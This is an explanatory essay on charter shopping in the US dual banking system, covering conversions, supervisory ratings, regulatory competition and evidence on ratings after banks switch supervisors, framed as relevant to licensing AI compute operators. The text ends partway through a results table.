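# Charter shopping in the dual banking system and what it implies for licensing AI compute operators

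## How does an American bank come to choose its own supervisor?

A bank charter is the licence that creates a bank. In the United States, a bank can get one from either a state or the federal government, an arrangement called the dual banking system. The choice determines which officials examine the bank, what fees it pays them and, to a large extent, which laws bind it. A bank can later convert from one charter to the other. When a bank chooses or changes its charter to get more favourable rules or supervision, critics call it charter shopping, while defenders of the system see it as healthy competition among regulators.

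The dispute matters beyond banking because of proposals to license compute operators, the companies that run large data centers of AI chips for themselves or for customers. An operator that could choose among state, federal and foreign licences would have roughly the kind of choice American banks have had since the Civil War. Such licensing is still mostly a proposal, so nearly all the evidence on how firms use this choice comes from banks.

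According to Redford's *Dual Banking*, a 1960s study of federalism, banking differed from every other regulated field in the country because the regulated firm picks the government that will regulate it. Redford added that a bank charter does more than an ordinary certificate of incorporation, since the government that issues it also uses it to control who enters the business and how they run it.

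### Two kinds of charter

The federal government chartered one national bank that operated from 1791 to 1811 and another that operated from 1817 to 1836. From then until 1863, only states chartered banks. That year Congress, needing money for the Civil War, created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to issue national charters. According to *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin 2019), a national bank had to hold a minimum amount of capital and government bonds. In return, it could issue national bank notes, which traded close to face value because Treasury securities backed them. Notes from state banks often traded at a discount.

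Many bankers turned the offer down, because they thought the national standards stricter than those of their own states. Congress responded in 1865 with a 10 percent tax on state bank notes. Salmon Chase, the Treasury Secretary behind the national system, had predicted that such a tax would "root out the heterogeneous local banks", and it nearly did. Redford counted 1,089 state banks in 1864 and 297 in 1866, while national banks went from 508 to 1,644. (He warned that his sources did not always agree, but the swing is far too large for that to matter.)

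State banking survived because bankers found that they could lend at a profit without issuing notes, using money from deposits in checking accounts, which were not taxed. By 1895 state banks outnumbered national banks again, by 3,774 to 3,706, and in 1964 there were 8,988 state banks and 4,722 national banks. The dual system therefore came about by accident, against the intention of the man who designed the national system. Redford also thought that Congress could end it at any time, for instance by requiring every bank that takes deposits to have a national charter. On his reading, the states keep their role in banking because Congress has chosen not to do so.

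### Who examines whom

A state bank has more than one possible federal supervisor because Congress kept adding agencies without merging the old ones. The Federal Reserve, founded in 1913 as a lender of last resort, needed to know the condition of the banks it might lend to, so it supervised the state banks that joined it as members. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed in 1933. Its creators apparently could not take banks from existing agencies, so it received the roughly 6,800 insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to supervise savings institutions, or thrifts.

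| Institution | Who issues the charter | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State member bank | A state | The state and the Federal Reserve, generally taking turns to examine |
| State nonmember bank | A state | The state and the FDIC, generally taking turns to examine |
| Federal thrift, 1989 to 2011 | OTS | OTS |

The Office of Thrift Supervision became part of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in July 2011, and the OCC's *Conversions to Federal Charter* (2017) announced procedures updated to reflect the merger. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own many banks, so it oversees the parent of any such bank, whatever charter the bank holds.

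A state bank can change its federal supervisor without giving up its state charter by joining or leaving the Federal Reserve. Mullin records that Colonial Bank of Montgomery, Alabama, did this in 1997, when it joined the Federal Reserve and left the FDIC's supervision. It took a national charter in 2003, then returned to an Alabama charter and FDIC supervision in 2008.

### What a conversion involves

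A bank needs different consents to enter the national system than to leave it. To enter, a state bank needs the votes of shareholders who own at least 51 percent of its stock and the approval of the Comptroller, the head of the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Section 8. Conversion of state banks into national banks* sets out these requirements and also forbids a conversion that would violate the law of the bank's state.

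A national bank converting to a state charter needs more from its owners, and much less from its supervisor, than a state bank converting to a national one. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires approval by a majority of the whole board and two-thirds of each class of stock. The bank must advertise the shareholders' meeting in a local newspaper for four weeks and write to every shareholder at least ten days ahead. Any shareholder who dissents can demand cash for his shares, at a value that three appraisers set. The new charter must also come from the state where the bank already is, so a national bank in Ohio cannot convert directly into a Texas state bank.

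A national bank does not need the OCC's permission to convert to a state charter. The OCC's *Termination of Federal Charter* (2019), a booklet in the agency's licensing manual, describes leaving as generally a business decision for the board and the owners. The bank applies to the state and to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, whichever will supervise it next, and sends the OCC a notice with a copy of the application. When the conversion takes effect, the bank gives back its charter and returns or destroys its examination reports, which remain the OCC's property. Since 2010 a bank under a serious enforcement order has not been able to convert in either direction, but apart from that limit the supervisor it is leaving cannot block the conversion. Even before the 2008 financial crisis, OCC regulations required approval to convert to a national charter but only notice to leave one.

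The officials who know a bank best can object to its switching supervisors but cannot block the switch, and the approval it needs comes from officials who would gain a bank. This need not lead to bad decisions, but it lets a bank leave its current supervisor if its shareholders and one other supervisor agree.

### The CAMELS rating

A bank may hope that changing its charter will also change its supervisory rating. Every supervisor in the table uses the same scale, the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal agencies coordinate their examinations, adopted it in 1979. Federal and state agencies share the system as an internal tool, as the FFIEC (1996) explained when it revised it, and they keep the ratings confidential.

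Examiners rate banks under a system that bankers call CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve (1996) announced that examiners would begin to use the newest component, sensitivity to market risk, in January 1997. Examiners grade each component and then give the bank a composite rating from 1, the best, to 5, the worst.

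Supervisors regard a bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 as sound. A 3 means they see weaknesses that need closer attention, and a 4 or 5 means serious trouble. According to Mullin, a poor rating brings higher supervisory fees, more frequent examinations, and delay when the bank asks permission to expand. These consequences tend to begin when a rating falls from 2 to 3. A smaller bank with ample capital can normally go 18 months between full examinations if it is rated 2, but only 12 if it is rated 3. The OCC's surcharge for weak banks also begins at 3. For a bank that wants to buy a rival, the delay may well matter more than the surcharge or the extra examinations.

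All this makes a supervisor's judgment worth money to a bank. Suppose two supervisors look at the same middling loan book, and one would rate the bank 3 while the other would give it the better rating of 2. The bank has a financial reason to prefer the second supervisor, even though no written rule has changed.

In May, the FFIEC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed revision of the rating scale that would tie ratings more closely to whatever materially affects a bank's financial condition. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, the proposal keeps the five grades but rewords each one, with less weight on policies, procedures and paperwork.

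### What a bank can gain

A bank may choose a charter to get a better rating or broader legal powers. In the 1860s legal powers were the main attraction, since only national banks could issue notes free of tax. Today the National Bank Act gives national banks a list of powers, such as making home loans, along with whatever incidental powers the business of banking requires. State law sets the powers of state banks. Many states have narrowed the difference by passing "wild card" or parity statutes, which let their own banks do whatever a national bank in the state may do. Texas markets its charter with the phrase "super parity".

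Fees are the plainest gain. The OCC charges each bank twice a year according to its size and condition. State agencies advertise against it: Mullin found Tennessee promoting lower fees and easier access to its officials, and the OCC cutting its own charges in 2019 with another cut to follow. (The OCC and most state agencies live on these fees, which gives them a reason to want more banks.)

A bank may also consider how easy a supervisor is to deal with. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, told Mullin that a small bank is more likely to get its phone call answered by a state regulator than by the OCC. A large bank may prefer a federal supervisor. Fifth Third, which operates across many states, won approval in 2019 to move to a national charter, and its spokesman said that one federal examiner would be more efficient than dealing with regulators state by state.

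Both reasons are respectable, and neither requires a supervisor to overlook anything. But "accommodating" also describes an examiner who lets bad loans pass. A bank that wanted such an examiner would presumably give the same public explanation as Fifth Third, so stated motives are weak evidence about why banks convert.

The remaining gain, freedom from other states' laws, has probably done the most to change what American consumers pay for credit.

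### Marquette and the export of interest rates

In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha, a national bank in Nebraska, sold credit cards by mail to people in Minnesota. Nebraska let it charge 18 percent a year on the first $999.99 of an unpaid balance and 12 percent above that. Minnesota capped interest at 12 percent but, to compensate, let banks charge an annual fee of up to $15. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis charged a $10 fee and complained that it was driving customers to the Omaha card. It sued to stop the Omaha bank's program in Minnesota until the program complied with Minnesota's cap.

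Customers might have left for the Omaha card, despite its higher rate, because it had no fee. On $500 unpaid for a year, ignoring compounding, the Omaha card cost $90 and the Marquette card $70 including its fee. Below a balance of about $167, though, the Omaha card was cheaper, and it was free for someone who paid for purchases in full every month.

The National Bank Act lets a national bank charge interest at the rate allowed by the state where it is "located." In *Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an Omaha bank issuing credit cards to Minnesotans was located in Nebraska. Minnesota had argued that the bank was located in Minnesota for this purpose because it systematically solicited Minnesotans for purchases from Minnesota merchants. The Court noted that the bank's charter named Omaha, and that the bank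 assessed applicants, issued cards, honored sales drafts and received payments there. Minnesotans had always been free to travel to Nebraska and borrow at Nebraska rates, and the Court reasoned that the mail only saved them the trip. It added that if location depended on where each customer used the card, no national bank could be sure which state's rate applied to it.

Minnesota also argued that Congress in 1864 had wanted national and state banks to compete on equal terms. The Court pointed out that Marquette was a national bank too. The two banks held the same kind of charter from the same federal agency, so the inequality lay between Nebraska and Minnesota and would have hurt any Minnesota bank, state or national. The Court largely accepted the claim that "exported" rates would make state caps ineffective, but answered that this weakness had been in the Act from the start and that only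 Congress could cure it. The version of the 1864 Act that first passed the House would have prevented this by setting a single maximum rate of 7 percent for every national bank, leaving no differences between states for a national bank to exploit.

Citibank acted on this about two years later. Inflation had raised its borrowing costs, while New York's caps limited the interest it could charge on its cards. Federal law allowed a national bank to set up in another state only if that state invited it, so Citibank approached Bill Janklow, the governor of South Dakota, whose farm economy was struggling. The legislature issued the invitation and passed a bill, drafted by the bank, to repeal the state's interest cap, which some legislators had already wanted to do. Citibank moved 300 card jobs to Sioux Falls, and South Dakota's lack of a cap then applied to its cardholders in every state. Other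 card lenders followed it to South Dakota. Delaware soon repealed its own cap to attract such lenders, and several more states did the same.

People still argue over whether this was good for borrowers. The number of cards in use more than doubled by 1990. Critics say the decision gutted every state's usury law without any legislature voting for it. Defenders reply that the old caps were largely ineffective, that banks had avoided them by charging fees, and that national competition among lenders served customers better. In 1991 the Senate voted for a 14 percent national cap on card interest, but the House never took it up.

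Citibank's move depended on a federal rule that applied the law of the state where a bank was located, and on one state willing to change its law in exchange for a few hundred jobs. It did not depend on a lenient supervisor, since the OCC supervised national banks in both New York and South Dakota. South Dakota bore little of the cost of dropping its cap, because most of the borrowers lived elsewhere.

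### Preemption

The interest-rate rule is a special case. A national charter's broader protection against state law comes from preemption, the principle that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Under *Barnett Bank* (1996), state law gives way when it prevents a national bank from exercising its federal powers or significantly interferes with that exercise. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Florida could not apply a law barring most banks from selling insurance to national banks, because a federal statute let them sell it in small towns. States may otherwise regulate national banks, and ordinary state rules on contracts, torts, property and debt collection often bind them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*.

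The value of a national charter depends on how broadly officials read "significantly interferes". In 2004 the OCC read it very broadly and declared a wide range of state laws preempted, including laws against predatory lending. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC then gave up their New York charters for national ones. State regulators, consumer advocates and some members of Congress disputed the OCC's authority to go so far, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* recounts. Congress sided largely with the critics in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which wrote the *Barnett Bank* test into the statute for state consumer finance laws and declared that federal banking law does not occupy the whole field.

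Courts have still had to work out what the test means. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on the money that home buyers keep in escrow for taxes and insurance. Bank of America, a national bank, paid nothing, and a federal appeals court sided with it, reasoning that any state control over a federal banking power is invalid, however small its effect. In *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and told the lower court to compare New York's law with the laws in earlier cases. For example, the Court had ruled that national banks could ignore a New York ban on the word "savings" in most banks' advertising but had to follow a Kentucky law that made banks hand over abandoned deposits. A bank considering a national charter to escape state law therefore has to guess, statute by statute, which earlier laws a court will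 find most similar.

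## Why would supervisors compete for banks, and does that lower standards?

A national bank can leave its supervisor without the supervisor's permission, and most chartering agencies depend on fees, so an examiner who lowers a bank's rating may cost the agency money. Critics say this produces "competition in laxity", in which supervisors relax their standards to attract or keep banks.

The argument is that officials want to keep the banks they supervise, because the banks pay their salaries or because an agency that oversees more of the industry has more influence. A bank facing a strict order can move, at some cost, to another supervisor, which may be more lenient because it wants to gain a bank. The officials drafting the order know this, so they sometimes write a weaker one or wait another year, even if the bank never threatens to leave.

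The argument fails if any part of it is false. An agency whose budget stays the same when a bank leaves has less reason to fear losing it, and a bank gains nothing by moving to a supervisor who would issue the same order. Officials also have a reason to be strict, since they take the blame when a bank fails. Most of the dispute is about how strong these pressures are, and the easiest to measure is the effect on an agency's budget.

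### Who pays for supervision?

The OCC gets no money from Congress. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006), by two FDIC economists, reports that assessment fees paid by national banks provided about 99 percent of the OCC's funding in 2004. State agencies charge their banks too, but each state bank also has a federal supervisor, which examines it for free. The Federal Reserve pays its examiners from interest on its Treasury securities, and the FDIC pays its examiners from the deposit insurance funds.

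Since a state agency and a federal one generally take turns to examine a state bank, the state has only part of the cost to recover. Blair and Kushmeider worked out what two hypothetical banks in good condition would have paid in 2002:

| Who charges the fee | Yearly fee, bank with $700 million in assets | Yearly fee, bank with $3.5 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $159,000 | $569,000 |
| North Carolina | $62,500 | $177,500 |
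| Arizona | $54,000 | $205,000 |
| Massachusetts | $52,000 | $227,000 |
| South Dakota | $35,000 | $175,000 |

The OCC charged at least two and a half times as much as any of these states, but the difference is small next to a bank's profits. If the smaller bank earned 1 percent on its assets, it would make $7 million a year, and moving from the OCC to Arizona would save it $105,000. Few banks would convert for that alone. Blair and Kushmeider argue that fees matter more as other differences shrink, and by 2006 they thought only one other large difference remained, national banks' freedom from some state laws.

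Mergers also reduced the agencies' fee income, because most fee schedules charge less per dollar of assets as a bank grows. Five national banks with one owner and $700 million in assets each would have paid the OCC a total of $718,680 in 2002, but only $569,000 after merging into one. The number of commercial banks fell from 14,482 in 1984 to 7,630 in 2004. The largest banks also needed more supervision than their fees allowed for, and the OCC kept a resident team of up to 50 examiners at each of the biggest.

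Fee funding makes the OCC independent of Congress, whereas an agency that depends on appropriations has to please legislators. The OCC (2002) pointed out that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of supervisors, put "operational independence and adequate resources" first in the core principles it adopted in 1997. But fees also make the OCC dependent on the banks that pay them.

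### What agencies do when banks leave

In 1994, 28 national banks converted to state charters, and 15 more did so in 1995. The OCC suffered a far larger loss when Chase Manhattan merged with Chemical Bank and kept Chemical's New York charter. From 1995 the OCC cut its fees repeatedly and stopped raising them with inflation, aiming the changes at the largest banks. Departures fell to about ten a year, then jumped again in 2001. When the OCC revised its fee schedule in 2002, banks with $2 million or less in assets faced an increase of at least 64 percent, while some larger banks, whose departure would have hurt the agency most, paid less than before.

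New York had the same experience when JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, which together had supplied about 30 percent of the state Banking Department's operating budget, left the state system in 2004. The department had already found that banks were paying for all of its work, though they were only a tenth of the institutions it licensed. It began charging the others too, including mortgage brokers and check cashers, and proposed a wild card law.

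The clearest evidence that fees can drive the choice of charter comes from savings institutions. After 1989, a state-chartered savings and loan had to pay fees to both its state and the new Office of Thrift Supervision, and Congress had removed most of the special powers that might have justified the extra fee. A state-chartered savings bank, whose federal supervisor was the FDIC, paid only the state. Of the 181 thrifts that opened between 1989 and 2004, only one chose a state savings and loan charter. In California, which offered no savings bank charter, the state-chartered share of thrifts fell from 73 percent in 1984 to zero in 2004. In Illinois, which created one, the share rose from 44 to 52 percent. Blair and Kushmeider considered whether thrifts were only trying to escape the bad reputation of the name "savings and loan", but many could change their names without changing charters.

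These episodes show agencies competing on price and legal powers, and firms responding. None of them shows an examiner letting a bad loan pass. Competition might lower standards less directly. An agency afraid to raise its fees may not be able to hire the examiners it needs, and Blair and Kushmeider thought the quality of examinations might suffer. The OCC (2001) complained that fee funding "works pro-cyclically", presumably meaning that supervision costs most in bad times, when the banks that pay for it have least to spare. According to a letter in the trade newspaper American Banker that argued the OCC's side, an agency that raises fees to cover a shortfall may only drive out more banks.

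### Burns's warning and Scott's defence

Arthur Burns, chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the best-known statement of the case against the system in October 1974, at a bankers' convention in Honolulu. The country had just had the two largest bank failures in its history. In Burns (1974), *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*, he told the bankers that their capital and loss reserves had fallen from almost 9 percent of assets in 1960 to about 6.5 percent at the end of 1973. He thought the most serious obstacle to better supervision was the structure of the agencies. Even on the kindest view, he said, it encouraged them to compete, "sometimes to relax constraints, sometimes to delay corrective measures". He added that his audience hardly needed telling that banks play the agencies off against one another. (Burns ran one of the competing agencies, so he was not a neutral witness.)

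Three years later, Kenneth Scott, a law professor at Stanford, defended the competition in *The Dual Banking System* (Scott 1977). Two critics, Butler and Macey (1988), give the fullest summary of his argument in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*. Scott compared agencies to firms that sell rival brands of regulation and care about their market share. He warned against pushing the comparison too far, because agencies fought harder to keep the banks they had than to win new ones. The OCC's fee cuts twenty years later fit that description well.

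Scott expected competition between agencies to keep widening what banks may do, which he welcomed because it let banks compete with other firms. He expected rules that protect depositors, such as minimum capital, to change very little. An agency that raised its standard alone would lose banks, and one that lowered its standard alone would be blamed if its banks failed.

That is a weaker defence than it first appears. If no agency is willing to raise a standard alone, the standard stays the same while the business it covers becomes riskier, so it protects less even though no one has relaxed it. Burns was describing much the same problem when he complained about delayed corrective measures, at a time when bank assets were growing by more than 15 percent a year and capital was not keeping up. The two men disagreed about whether the system was good on balance, but Scott's model supports a good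 part of Burns's claim.

Scott also argued that competition need not make supervision lax. A bank's managers want to maximize its value, so they should choose the rules that do so, and a reputation for weak supervision would presumably put off customers and investors. This argument works where the people who deal with a firm bear the cost of its mistakes, but federally insured depositors mostly do not.

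### Choice as protection against a bad supervisor

Having a single supervisor instead of competing ones can also do harm. It may be arbitrary or slow, or existing banks may capture it, so that it serves them and keeps newcomers out. A witness at a House hearing in 1965 praised the dual system for its "opportunity to escape arbitrary supervision". Scott thought the system's main benefit was that it prevented a single industry cartel from forming under one agency. He later described the Banking Act of 1933 as an attempt to create such a cartel, dividing markets and fixing prices to limit competition.

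This argument has some support from the record of James Saxon, Comptroller of the Currency from 1961 to 1966, who approved new national banks much more freely than his predecessors had. Saxon reportedly said that he had probably made more new millionaires than anyone else in the country. Butler and Macey inferred from the demand for new charters that earlier state and federal officials had protected existing banks' profits by restricting entry. State charters have also helped new products get started. According to Blair and Kushmeider, state banks introduced interest-bearing checking accounts, adjustable-rate mortgages, home equity loans and automatic teller machines.

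So a choice of supervisors has value. But a bank can use the right to leave to escape a deserved order as easily as an unreasonable one, and it will describe both cases the same way.

### Is the competition a myth?

Butler and Macey thought the competition both sides were arguing about hardly existed. Federal law could override state law, and any bank that wanted deposit insurance, in practice nearly every bank, had to follow the FDIC's rules. National banks could open branches only where state law allowed state banks to, and wild card statutes automatically gave state banks the powers of national banks. A bank also could not branch across state lines, so it could choose only between its own state's charter and a federal one.

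Their best example concerns the reserves that banks must hold against deposits. Federal Reserve members had to keep some of these reserves in accounts that paid no interest, while many states let their banks hold them in interest-earning securities. By the late 1970s, state banks were leaving the Federal Reserve at record rates. Under Scott's theory, the Federal Reserve should have lowered its requirement to win them back. Instead, in 1980 Congress imposed federal reserve requirements on every bank, whatever its charter.

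Butler and Macey concluded that the agencies behave like a stable cartel. Cartels last when there are few sellers and cheating is easy to spot and can be punished. Each state had two sellers of charters, the rules were public, and Congress could punish a state that cheated.

The point about cheating holds for written rules but not for supervision. Anyone can read a state's capital requirement, but CAMELS ratings are confidential, so almost nobody outside the agencies can see that an examiner gave a bank a 2 where another would have given it a 3. By the logic of cartels, competition should then shift from written rules to examiners' judgment, where it is hardest to detect. Whether ratings do improve when a bank switches supervisors is an empirical question.

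The history since 1988 also counts against them. Congress opened the way to interstate branching in 1994, and so many national banks began leaving that the OCC took fright and cut its prices. Even the reserve requirement episode supports them only in part. Banks were leaving over a difference in rules, so there was competition, and it stopped when Congress set one requirement for everybody. Their evidence does show that a federal floor can end competition on whatever the floor covers. The 1991 banking law did something similar when it barred state banks, with some exceptions, from activities closed to national banks. The law professor Heidi Schooner wrote in *Recent Challenges to the Persistent Dual Banking System* (1996) that this significantly reduced what was left to compete over.

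Butler and Macey's more lasting argument is that competition, if it were real, would do harm. They drew on economists' conditions for useful competition between governments, one of which is that all the consequences of a government's laws fall on its own territory. Deposit insurance breaks this condition. A state that lets its banks take large risks gets the loans and the jobs, while an insurance fund that banks all over the country pay into covers the losses. In 1988 the premium was also the same for reckless and careful banks. Butler and Macey did not think a single federal regulator was a good solution either, because it would have no reason to innovate or to let new banks in. They preferred to charge each bank a premium that matched its risk, allow branching everywhere, and then let the states compete.

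Arthur Wilmarth, a defender of the dual system, has replied that the laxity argument overlooks how badly officials want to avoid bank failures. Schooner agreed that a failure hurts a state by eliminating jobs and reducing public confidence, even if the state treasury pays nothing. But she doubted that this incentive was as strong as the federal government's, given that the savings and loan cleanup had cost an estimated $160 billion. A supervisor also loses a departing bank's fees at once, whereas the failure that a strict order would have prevented may come years later, after the officials concerned have moved on.

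### An invented example

Suppose an agency raises $100 million a year in fees, $12 million of it from one firm. Its examiners draft an order that would cost the firm $20 million a year. Moving to a rival supervisor would cost the firm a one-time $5 million. The rival charges the same fee and would not impose the order.

The order costs $5 million a quarter, so moving pays for itself in three months. If the firm expects the order to last three years, leaving saves it $60 million, or $55 million after the cost of moving. Its threat to leave is therefore credible despite that cost.

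The rival supervisor's response matters much more. If the rival would impose the same order, the firm loses $5 million by moving, so its threat to leave is a bluff. If the firm is unsure, moving still pays on average over three years unless the chance of facing the same order is above about 92 percent.

The agency loses 12 percent of its income if the firm leaves. It might save $7 million by letting go of the examiners who covered the firm, which leaves a gap of $5 million. To fill the gap, it would have to raise everyone else's fees by nearly 6 percent, or by nearly 14 percent if it can save nothing. The agency could instead soften the order until the firm prefers to stay. The firm will accept any order that costs it less than $5 million over three years, or about $1.7 million a year, which is less than a tenth of what the examiners thought necessary. Any harm the full order would have prevented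 falls on customers or on an insurance fund, so it does not appear in the agency's accounts.

Now suppose all fees go into a common pool that pays each agency a fixed budget. The firm still gains $55 million by leaving, so its threat to leave is as credible as before. But the agency has $100 million whether or not the firm stays, and the rival earns nothing by taking it in. Officials might still mind losing jurisdiction. And if the pool paid agencies according to the assets they supervise, the agency would again lose $12 million when the firm left.

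John Hawke, then Comptroller of the Currency, proposed something close to this for banks in Hawke (2000), *Deposit Insurance Reform and the Cost of Bank Supervision*. Under his plan, interest on the deposit insurance funds would have paid for all state and federal bank supervision. The American Banker letter said that the funds earned well over the amount needed, and that dividing the money by a fixed formula would keep the FDIC from controlling other agencies' budgets. Blair and Kushmeider objected that states with expensive agencies would gain at the expense of states with frugal ones, and that no agency would have much reason to keep its costs down. Costs would also shift between banks. If a flat charge on domestic deposits had covered the roughly $698 million that the OCC and the states spent in 2002, Bank of America would have paid about $23 million more that year, and Citibank, which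 relied much less on such deposits, about $14 million less. Congress has routinely rejected the more direct remedy of charging state banks for their federal examinations.

If the agencies go back to collecting separate fees, but the order follows the firm to any new supervisor, leaving costs the firm $5 million and saves it nothing. The agency can then impose the full order without risking its $12 million in fees. This depends on the rival enforcing an order it did not write. If the rival lifted the three-year order after one year, the firm would spend $5 million to save $40 million, and its threat to leave would be credible again. The rule also does not cover a firm that expects an order and leaves before the examiners have put anything in writing.

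## What happens to a bank's rating and its risk of failure after it switches?

Colonial Bank left the OCC in 2008 while the agency's examiners were preparing to lower its rating from the 2 they had given it the year before. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, reports that the OCC thought its examiners' findings had prompted the move. The OCC said the bank's managers became "argumentative and recalcitrant" and looked for another charter without telling the agency.

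Colonial's new supervisors, the FDIC and Alabama's banking department, lowered its rating to 3 only three months after it switched charters. The bank failed in August 2009 with about $25 billion in assets. *Colonial failure gets more expensive* (Barr, 2010) put the FDIC's loss at $3.8 billion, $1 billion above the first estimate. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010) attributed the failure to loans to property developers, risky mortgage securities and an alleged fraud in the bank's mortgage lending business. It also found that the OCC, the FDIC and the state had all raised concerns about Colonial's risk management in the years before it failed. According to American Banker's *I.G. Endorses FDIC in Colonial Failure*, the inspector general thought the FDIC had "properly" handled the bank's last 14 months. Colonial is good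 evidence that a bank may switch to avoid a downgrade, but not that its next supervisor will be lenient.

### Vineyard and Silverton

Vineyard Bank of Corona, California, gained more from switching. It was a national bank from 1981 to 2001, then took a state charter. In 2005 the FDIC and California's regulators made its board adopt a resolution limiting growth to 25 percent a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B*. Such resolutions are secret and cannot be enforced in court. That December the bank applied for a national charter. The OCC examined it, rated it 2 and approved the conversion in May 2006, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Vineyard Bank, National Association* (2010).

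An OCC official later told the Treasury's auditors that the agency had not known about some of the steps the previous supervisors had taken, and that knowing would have affected the rating. The OCC rated Vineyard 2 again in 2007, at its first full examination after the conversion. The auditors thought the examiners should have reached a different conclusion about the bank's risk controls, and they called the approval process flawed. Vineyard failed in 2009. Rezende notes that the auditors did not suggest the OCC had deliberately overlooked the bank's weaknesses.

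Silverton Bank was a state bank and a member of the Federal Reserve, which had rated it 2. OCC examiners looked at it in May 2007, before its conversion, and found significant weaknesses, but they left the rating at 2. Silverton became a national bank that August, and its assets then grew faster, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silverton Bank, N.A.* (2010). The OCC did not examine it in full until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last full examination, although the limit for a bank like Silverton was 12 months. The OCC lowered the rating from 2 to 5 in a single step, and the bank failed in 2009. The inspector general thought the OCC should have delayed the conversion until the bank had dealt with the weaknesses the examiners had found.

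In these two cases the switch gave the bank more time, because the new supervisor knew too little or acted too slowly. But inspectors general write these reviews only after a bank has failed, so they leave out every bank that switched and prospered. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, and more than a tenth of all banks made at least one. To learn whether switching usually helps a bank's rating, one has to compare banks that switched with banks that stayed.

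### Ratings after a switch

Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, made that comparison using confidential ratings from examinations between 1993 and 2012. His sample was commercial banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets, in 2012 dollars. He counted a bank as a switcher if it had moved between a national and a state charter in the year before the examination. He mainly looked at whether the bank then received a poor rating (3, 4 or 5), because extra examinations and higher fees begin at 3.

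Banks that switched charters received fewer poor ratings. Examiners gave poor ratings in 11.8 percent of examinations of banks that kept a national charter and 6.3 percent of examinations of banks that had just left one. Among state banks, the figures were 13.0 percent for those that stayed and 3.1 percent for those that had become national banks. The difference was largest among banks already in some trouble. About a third of the national banks rated 3 were upgraded at their next examination if they kept their charters, compared with about two-thirds if they left. Such upgrades should have been rare, since the agencies' 2009 joint statement on conversions said a bank's existing rating should stay in place when the bank switches.

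Banks that switch may get better ratings because their new supervisors turn away weak applicants, rather than because those supervisors are lenient. Rezende therefore compared banks with the same previous rating and similar size, profits, capital, bad loans and mix of business, allowing for differences between states and years, and still found a gap. For a typical national bank, the chance of a poor rating fell from 12 percent to 5 percent if it moved to a state charter. For a typical state bank, it fell from 13 percent to 4 percent if it became national. A simpler statistical method gave smaller drops, of about 5 and 4 percentage points respectively.

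One of his results points the other way. When he used the whole scale from 1 to 5 instead of only the cutoff between 2 and 3, state banks that became national got slightly worse ratings than those that kept their state charters. State banks with the top rating of 1 were about half as likely to keep it if they switched. Newly national banks received a 2 in 81 percent of their examinations and a 1 in 16 percent, while banks that stayed received a 1 in 36 percent.

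Ratings bunched at 2 seem to come from examiners who do not yet know a bank and give it the most common rating, because examiners who wanted to please new banks would presumably give more 1s. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this in *Supervision as Information Production*. They built a model that predicts supervisory ratings from public data with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Examiners' ratings stayed closer to the model's predictions when examiners had less access to private information, for instance because they worked farther from the bank. The study covered ratings of companies that own banks, so applying the result to banks with a new supervisor is only an inference.

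### Using fees to separate cause from selection

Two banks can look alike in an economist's data and still differ in ways their examiners can see. If the better of the two is the one that switches, its better rating is not evidence about its new supervisor. Rezende could not assign charters at random, so he used assessment fees as an instrument, which is something that influences whether banks switch charters but is unrelated to how well they are run.

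Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid the OCC, and what it would have paid its state, if it had been rated 1 or 2 and had no sister banks. He did not use actual fees because the OCC charges badly rated banks more. The calculated fees depend only on the bank's size and the fee schedule. Because size might also affect ratings, he allowed for a smooth relationship between the two. The remaining variation in fees came from jumps and bends in the schedules, differences between states, and changes in the OCC's prices over time.

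New York's fees had a jump of this kind at $50 million in assets. In 2012 it charged a state bank with $49 million about $13,000 a year and one with $51 million nearly $37,000. The OCC would have charged either bank about $31,000. A state charter was therefore much cheaper than a national one just below $50 million and more expensive just above it, but the quality of a bank's loans doesn't change at that line. If more banks switch where the fees favor it, and banks in that position also have better ratings, the switching is probably the reason.

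Rezende put this into two equations and estimated them together:

- A bank receives a poor rating if (its measured condition) + (the effect of switching, if it switched) + *u* is above zero.
- A bank switches if (its measured condition) + (the effect of fees) + *v* is above zero.

Here *u* and *v* stand for all of the bank's unobserved characteristics. If *u* and *v* tend to move together, hidden problems lead banks to switch. If they move in opposite directions, hidden strengths lead banks to switch, and the simple comparison makes the new supervisors look better than they are.

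Fees predicted switching. The gap between OCC and state fees typically varied by 15 cents per $1,000 of assets, or $15,000 a year for a bank with $100 million. When the gap widened by that much, the share of national banks leaving for a state charter rose from 1.59 to 2.22 percent a year. A similar change in favor of the national charter raised the share of state banks leaving from 0.26 to 0.89 percent. In both groups, the fee a bank was already paying mattered more than the fee it would pay after moving.

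The estimated effect of switching on ratings then grew:

| Direction of the switch | Chance of a poor rating if the bank stays | After switching, simple estimate | After switching, estimate using fees | Examinations of switchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
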